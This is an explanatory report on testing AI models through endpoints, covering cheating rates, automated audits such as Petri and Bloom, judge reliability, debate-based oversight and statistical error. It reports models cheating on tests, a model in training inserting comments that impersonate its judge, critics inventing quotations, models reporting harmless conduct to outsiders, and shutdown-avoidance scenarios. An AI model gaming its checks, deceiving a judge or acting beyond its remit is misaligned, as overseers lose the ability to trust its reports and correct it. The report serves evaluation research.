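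| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be sampling error, but the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model could be almost as good as GPT-6.2 Astra or about as bad as Gemini 4 Neon.

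A score, like an average success rate, can hide differences between scenarios. A score of 4% could come from a model that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Faisal reports that the company pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

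Rogero wrote in September 2026 that models were increasingly cheating on tests. Gray Swan's figures suggest this is not true of every developer's newest models, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5.

### How an automated audit works

Each of these tests is designed to detect a fault that someone has already thought of, and building one by hand can take weeks. In 2025, Anthropic released two open-source tools that use language models to automate much of the work. Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs.

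A Petri audit involves three models: the target under test, an auditor that runs the conversation and a judge that scores it.

1. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario. One built-in seed describes a user in a manic episode who wants the model to endorse their ideas.
2. The auditor invents the details, writes the target's system prompt and sends the first message in the role of the user.
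3. If the target tries to use a tool, such as one for reading email, the auditor makes up a plausible result and returns it. No real email account exists.
4. The auditor continues the conversation, by default for up to 30 turns. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
5. The judge reads the whole transcript and scores it on features such as deception and sycophancy, citing the messages that support each score.
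6. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

The auditor can test the target entirely through an ordinary endpoint. In its first study, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds, all over a public API. An optional feature lets the auditor write the opening words of the target's reply, but many developers' endpoints no longer allow this, so Petri now leaves the feature off by default.

Researchers can also use Petri for paired tests. Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they found evidence of wrongdoing, then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported the wrongdoing to outsiders much less often when their instructions no longer encouraged them to act independently. Some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets, which suggests they were following a familiar story more than weighing the harm.

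Petri 2.0, from January 2026, had 181 seeds. Two auditor models ran every seed on each target, and three judges from different companies scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and rarely deceived users. The scores are useful for comparing models but do not show how often a behaviour happens in normal use, because they depend on how many seeds invite it.

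Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. A full audit takes a few hours, and the API fees are significant. The auditor usually uses the most tokens because it rereads the conversation before each of its turns.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

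Bloom starts from a description of a behaviour instead of a list of scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages. A model first works out what the researcher wants to measure. It then writes varied scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and another model conducts the conversations while playing the user and simulating the tools. A judge finally scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate:

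elicitation rate = transcripts scoring 7 or more / all transcripts

The researchers used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including endorsing a user's delusions and trying to avoid shutdown. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, 19,200 in all. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days.

To check that Bloom measures what it should, the researchers wrote system prompts that gave a model ten quirks, such as promoting itself. The models that conducted and judged the conversations did not receive these prompts. Bloom distinguished the quirky model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often.

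Later versions combine the two tools. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* generates seeds and scoring rules from a description of a behaviour, then uses Petri to run the audits.

### Can the judge be trusted?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts exactly as the humans did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

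Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed most on transcripts where the behaviour was obvious or absent. Agreement on these transcripts matters more than agreement on those with middling scores, because the elicitation rate depends only on whether a score reaches 7. The few large disagreements often involved technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

Judge models also differ in consistency. When models scored the same transcript five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. A consistent judge can still be wrong every time, so testers need to compare its scores with human scores as well as repeat the scoring.

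The auditor, the model that conducts the conversation, can affect the result as much as the judge does. One quirk made the target increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. With Opus 4.1 as the auditor, the quirky model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 it scored only one point higher. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor did a poor job. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises researchers to check for failed audits first, keep the scoring rules fixed, and look at differences between models more than at absolute scores.

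Part of the variation comes from the target itself. Gupta and colleagues repeated each scenario five times and found that results were stable when the average score was very high or very low and varied most when it was in the middle. The formula for paired inputs gives the same pattern, because 2p(1 − p), the chance that two replies to the same prompt differ, is greatest when p is 0.5. Scenarios with average scores in the middle therefore need the most repeats.

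### Unrealistic scenarios

An invented company with invented emails can look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how artificial Petri's coding scenarios look by showing a judge model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asking it to pick out the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly in 4.6% of comparisons for standard Petri audits of cheating, and in 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool descriptions and code.

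Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring about earlier results, but the judge could still usually tell that an audit was a test, and the comparison covered one model with 50 audits per condition.

Some scenarios look like tests whatever the details. In one, the target model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With real materials added, the scenario still fooled the judge in almost none of the comparisons, and rewriting it raised the share only to 15.0%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests, so part of the problem is that dangerous situations are rare in ordinary use.

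Making a test more realistic can make its scores harder to interpret. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic hid the opportunities for misconduct among routine material and made them appear later. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggest that some had missed the opportunity, so a lower score did not necessarily mean better conduct.

Meridian Labs' *Dish* runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, with the product's own system prompt and tools. But the auditor still makes up most of the tool results, so it can reveal the test to the target by contradicting itself.

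### Forecasting rare behaviour

A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests would probably not appear in a test of 1,000 conversations, but it would occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from a small sample. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, then study how the highest of these chances grows as the number of prompts increases.

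The highest chance, p_max, follows a regular pattern as the number of prompts, n, grows:

−log p_max(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants that the tester fits to the sample. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore divides −log p_max by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p_max has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.2 for a million. The worst of a million prompts would then have about a one-in-15 chance of producing the answer, far higher than any prompt in the sample.

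Log-probabilities are especially useful when the dangerous output is a fixed piece of text, such as the name of a chemical, because estimating a one-in-a-million chance by sampling would take millions of replies to a single prompt. Testers without log-probabilities can sample repeatedly, but this only works for prompts that produce the behaviour reasonably often.

The researchers forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Such forecasts assume that the pattern continues and that the test prompts resemble those the model will later receive. If users start asking for things the sample did not include, the tester has to draw a new sample and fit the curve again.

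## Can oversight of stronger models be studied through an API?

Judge models in automated audits have to recognise bad work, which gets harder as the models they judge become more capable. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model. A developer might need such a method to check a large program that none of its staff could have written.

Researchers can test these oversight methods through an endpoint, because a test needs only the text the models write and the judge's verdict. But developers would mostly use the methods in training, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, and testing how well that works requires changing a model's weights.

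### Putting the judge at a disadvantage

Experimenters can't check a judge's verdict on a model's answer if nobody can check the answer itself. They therefore ask questions whose answers they already know and make the judge weaker. They can do this by hiding information from the judge, recruiting people who know little about the subject, or using a smaller model. They then measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known answers.

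*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people could consult an unreliable chatbot about difficult questions. They did substantially better with the chatbot than on their own, and better than the chatbot alone.

Later experiments gave the judge more structured help. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge can usually ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In most consultancy experiments, however, the model is instructed to defend the wrong answer half the time.

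In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models this way, with a human deciding which debater gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent. In critique, a simpler method, one model answers and a second says whether it agrees and why.

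A judge can also break a task into parts that are easier to check, such as the steps of a proof. A false claim is less likely to survive several checks than one, unless the judge makes the same mistake each time. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for checking individual steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming. Open-ended work often has no clear right answer at each step, and according to the survey, it is too early to rank the methods for such work.

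### A debate from question to verdict

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s:

1. The researchers write two statements. The true one says that the policy constrained an existing market, and the false one says that it focused on exploratory research.
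2. The software assigns each statement to a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5.
3. Each copy writes an argument of up to 100 words without seeing what the other is writing. They do this three times, and can read the earlier rounds before each new one.
4. The judge chooses a statement before reading the debate and gives a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
5. The judge reads the debate, chooses again and gives a new rating.
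6. The researchers compare both choices with the correct answer.

A debate experiment with a human judge needs an endpoint only for the debaters, while an AI judge requires either a second endpoint or a separate prompt to the same one.

### The experiments of 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the judge weaker by hiding a science-fiction story from it. The debaters could read and quote the story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and the debate. Software marked each quotation that matched the text. The table gives judge accuracy.

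| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | About 89%, from earlier research |

After a debate, people who had not read the story did almost as well as people who had. Their more confident verdicts were also more accurate. When the researchers dropped verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on those was 94%.

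The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. The selection relied on log-probabilities, so the method required an endpoint that returned them but did not require access to the weights.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability:

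P(first debater wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of debates. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

The consultancy comparison has a flaw, which Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability a, whether or not it is right. Since the consultant defends each answer equally often, the judge's accuracy is:

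½a + ½(1 − a) = 50%

A judge this gullible does no better than chance, so debate can beat consultancy without being especially good. Michael says debate still did better in later work with a better-calibrated judge.

A more basic objection is that the judge's disadvantage was artificial. A developer supervising a very capable model may have the same documents as the model and still not follow its reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that, in Khan and colleagues' results, verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations and arguments together. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the debaters finding relevant passages rather than exposing each other's bad reasoning.

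Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and image interpretation, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about 5 million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate gave a clear advantage only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On text questions without a hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

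The judges sometimes failed to use good arguments from the debaters. The researchers closely read 12 failures on a logic task and found that the judge had made a reasoning error in 11 of them, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

Debate looked better when the researchers considered only cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were as convinced by the model's wrong choices as by its right ones. With an opponent present, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

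### How large can the gap in ability be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They gave each model one Elo rating as a debater and another as a judge, then compared these with a general rating based on which models' answers people prefer. In debates on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, judge ratings rose with general ability, while debater ratings stayed flat.

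They also modelled oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This works only if every stage succeeds. With a total gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. At that gap, the best arrangement for debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for three other oversight games.

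The comparison probably makes debate look more effective than it is. Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chooses between two answers, so a judge who guesses should be right about half the time.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy because no model had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

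The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Stronger model | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked the solution, without critic | Judge checked the solution, with critic |
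|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's view instead of testing it. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. The gain also depends on the prompt, since a simpler one cut it to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing.

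The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. A developer could therefore use a single critique, which costs less than a full debate. Before relying on this method, the developer could use an endpoint to check that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge tests the critic's claims.

These experiments also need accurate answer keys. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of related experiments, reports that the machine-generated labels in several datasets were often wrong. The researchers corrected one dataset and abandoned three others.

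### Trials with human judges

People also seem to benefit from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues' trials involved 507 people. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and then answered the same question again. It did not improve in the consultancy group, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the group started well below the consultancy group and its final score is compatible with guessing. Its percentages fit a sample of about 90 people, which gives the final score a margin of error of about 10 points.

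Combining several judges' verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve on their individual verdicts.

Among AI judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

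The stronger AI judges had less room to improve than the people did because they already knew most of the answers. The researchers therefore wrote true or false beliefs into the judges' system prompts, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but still did not help Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the system prompt requires only an ordinary endpoint. The researchers also tried to strengthen the beliefs by altering activations, which they could do only with open-weight models.

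### Can a good argument for a wrong answer win?

Debate assumes that the truth has an advantage, but a judge may prefer whichever side sounds better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using AI debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, include more jargon or logical fallacies, or make more use of information the judge had already seen. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

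Among 369 participants, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The trial was too small to show which techniques worked. The researchers had kept only debates in which the changes swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical jargon or padding might have less effect. But a model trained to win debates would also learn to keep the techniques that work. In real training, both sides could learn them, and the effects might partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because only one side used the techniques in each debate.

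People may be especially easy to mislead when they have no firm view. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that in conversations with AI, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. Those who were already confident in the truth resisted false claims better. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

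Debaters can also be too honest for a realistic test. Khan and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, used models whose developers had trained them to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with helpful-only models. This would still require only an endpoint, but the developer would have to provide access to such a model. Two capable debaters could also cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their analysis.

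### Where testing ends and training begins

All these experiments test whether a judge gives accurate verdicts on the output of existing models. A developer also needs to know what a model learns when it is trained with those verdicts as its reward. During training, the model can try millions of arguments and repeat the ones that win, so it may find weaknesses in the judge that no existing debater would have used.

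Some researchers imitate training by searching for stronger arguments or prompts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) improved debaters by repeatedly rewriting their prompts and keeping the most successful ones. Judge accuracy rose along with the debaters' Elo ratings. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* sampled many arguments for both sides and selected among them. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. Both methods can work through an endpoint, but they explore far fewer strategies than training does and leave the model's weights unchanged.

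An endpoint is also not enough to study whether a strong model can outperform the weaker model that supervises it (weak-to-strong generalisation). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the experiment, in which researchers fine-tune a strong model on a weak model's labels. They can collect the labels and test the finished model through an endpoint, but the fine-tuning requires the weights or a training API.

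Early results from training models to debate were encouraging but small. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points.

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind found a benefit that tests of existing models could not have shown. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. The reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged the solutions. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

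Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the same model to act as a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

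(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

An endpoint would have been enough for the judge, since its weights never changed. But to train a closed model this way, outsiders would need a training API that supports reinforcement learning and accepts rewards from their own judge. Using a fixed critic through an API did not solve the problem, because preliminary runs with one did no better than training without a critic.

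Training also changed which protocols looked useful. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals when they tested existing models, but in the training experiment, a rebuttal helped when they made the judge weaker. Two other methods meant to make solutions easier to judge, showing them in pairs and dividing them into numbered steps, did worse than the ordinary set-up without a critic.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write long critiques that persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With the weaker judge, the critic sometimes invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also caution that judges may find it harder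 to detect persuasive but wrong arguments outside mathematics, on tasks with no objective answer.

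## How far can endpoint results be trusted and repeated?

A score from an endpoint is an estimate based on a limited number of replies, so it can be wrong by chance. Testers can reduce that error by collecting more replies, but they cannot repeat the test on the same system if the provider has since changed or withdrawn it.

### How large is the sampling error?

Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random sample from a much larger set, and asks how far the score might be from the model's average over the whole set. When every answer is right or wrong, the standard error is

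SE = √[s(1 − s)/n]

where s is the score and n the number of questions. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the result is 60% plus or minus about 7 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula breaks down when a model never fails. With a failure rate of zero in the sample, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved that failure was impossible. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate, p, could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and setting this to 5% gives

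p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of trials, all without a failure. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million such trials, and the limit would still apply only to the kinds of request the tester had sampled.

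Whether a clean record is enough also depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test, with the starting assumption working like a legal presumption. If a regulator presumes that a system fails more than 1% of the time, the developer can rebut this with about 300 clean trials. If the limit is 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000. If the regulator presumes that the system is acceptable, the developer passes without running any trials.

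### Related questions and repeated runs

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one document, and a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. If the questions come in groups of m, and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 200 questions, ten on each of 20 documents, and a correlation of 0.5 between scores on questions about the same document, the margin of error rises by a factor of about 2.3, from 7 points to 16.

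Miller found a factor of just over three on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The factor was 1.9 on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.1 on another reading test, so testers have to calculate it for each benchmark.

Ten runs of each of 30 prompts are not 300 independent trials. If the model treats a given prompt the same way every time, the tester has only 30 useful observations. Even if the tester sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

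### Getting more precision from the same questions

Scores also vary because the model draws its words at random. The same model tested twice can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations. With K replies to each question, the variance of the score is

(variance between questions + average variance within questions / K) / n

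In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because they don't reduce the variance between questions. For 200 questions, the margin of error would fall from 6.9 percentage points with one reply each to 4.9 with four, and could never go below 4.0.

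Log-probabilities reach that limit with one request per question, provided that the model answers with a single token and does not reason first.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness, though it may look easier. A model that picks the right answer 51% of the time would then always get the question right, and one that picks it 49% of the time would always get it wrong. In a true-or-false version of the example, this rounding triples the variance between questions. It can also change the average score. In another of Miller's examples, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% with the same model.

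When two models answer the same questions, testers can measure the difference between them more precisely by comparing their answers question by question. Suppose one model scores 60% and the other 65% on the same 200 questions. If the tester treats the scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the five-point difference is about 9.5 points. If the models tend to miss the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, comparing question by question reduces the margin to 6.7 points. That is still larger than the difference, so the lead could be due to chance.

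### What precision costs

The cost of a test is the number of attempts multiplied by the tokens per attempt and the price per token, which varies by token type. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens (input the provider has already processed and stored). The caching discount matters for agents because the scaffold resends the whole record at every step.

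AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, cost roughly $85. At the full input price it would have cost at least $500, so most of the tokens must have been cached. For example, 97 million cached tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $83.50.

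AISI ran each model ten times. The table adds the cost of 40 runs, which would halve the margin of error.

| Model | One run | Ten runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $850 | $3,400 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $460 | $1,840 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $12 | $48 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so it may have paid different amounts. Showing that Opus 4.6 fails at some step less than 1% of the time would take about 300 runs without a failure and cost about $25,500.

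Coding benchmarks can also be expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks that include images, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models. It proposes predicting from an agent's early steps whether a run will succeed, and stopping the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that saves money by adding runs where the results are still uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

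### Why identical requests get different replies

Cen and Alur argue that testers can attribute evidence from queries to the AI system itself, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. But this applies only to the system that answered the queries, which may not be the model named in the request or the system that will answer next month.

Even an unchanged system may give different answers to the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines asked an open-weight Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

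Replies to the same prompt can differ because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the effect strongest in reasoning models, where an early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and change the model's accuracy.

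When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model, compared with 26 for the standard software. Testers who host a model themselves can choose to accept the delay. Those who use someone else's endpoint can't make that choice, so they should expect a repeated test to give a similar score but not identical text.

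### Changes behind the same name

A provider can change the weights, system prompt, filters or serving software without renaming the endpoint, and collecting more replies will not average out such a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X received a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the third.

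Filters are a particular concern for tests of dangerous capabilities because a provider can change a model's biology score by adjusting the filters, without changing the model.

Some changes are accidents that the provider doesn't notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so testers who used the same model through different hosts could have got different results. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong server, which could have spoiled a whole agent run.

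Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

### Checking which model is answering

A tester can check for changes by comparing two sets of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method for language models:

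1. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten replies to each prompt from both.
2. Software compares pairs of replies position by position and counts the matching tokens.
3. It calculates a distance between the two sets:

   distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

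4. It shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two systems probably differ.

This is the excess change rate from paired-input tests, apart from a factor of two, with mismatched tokens counted instead of changed verdicts. In simulations with 25 prompts, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save money).

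Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per endpoint. Eleven gave replies that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. If the test wrongly flags 5% of faithful endpoints, only one or two would have failed by chance. Some endpoints' replies differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's replies would have.

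Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones, or a reseller's endpoint with the developer's.

Log-probabilities make frequent checks much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent endpoints the single letter "x" every hour, requested one token and recorded the log-probabilities that came with it. At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for hourly checks by Gao and colleagues' method. In experiments on open models, their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

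Over more than four months, researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints. None were on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself, and 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a month-long evaluation would have about a 7% chance of spanning a change. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

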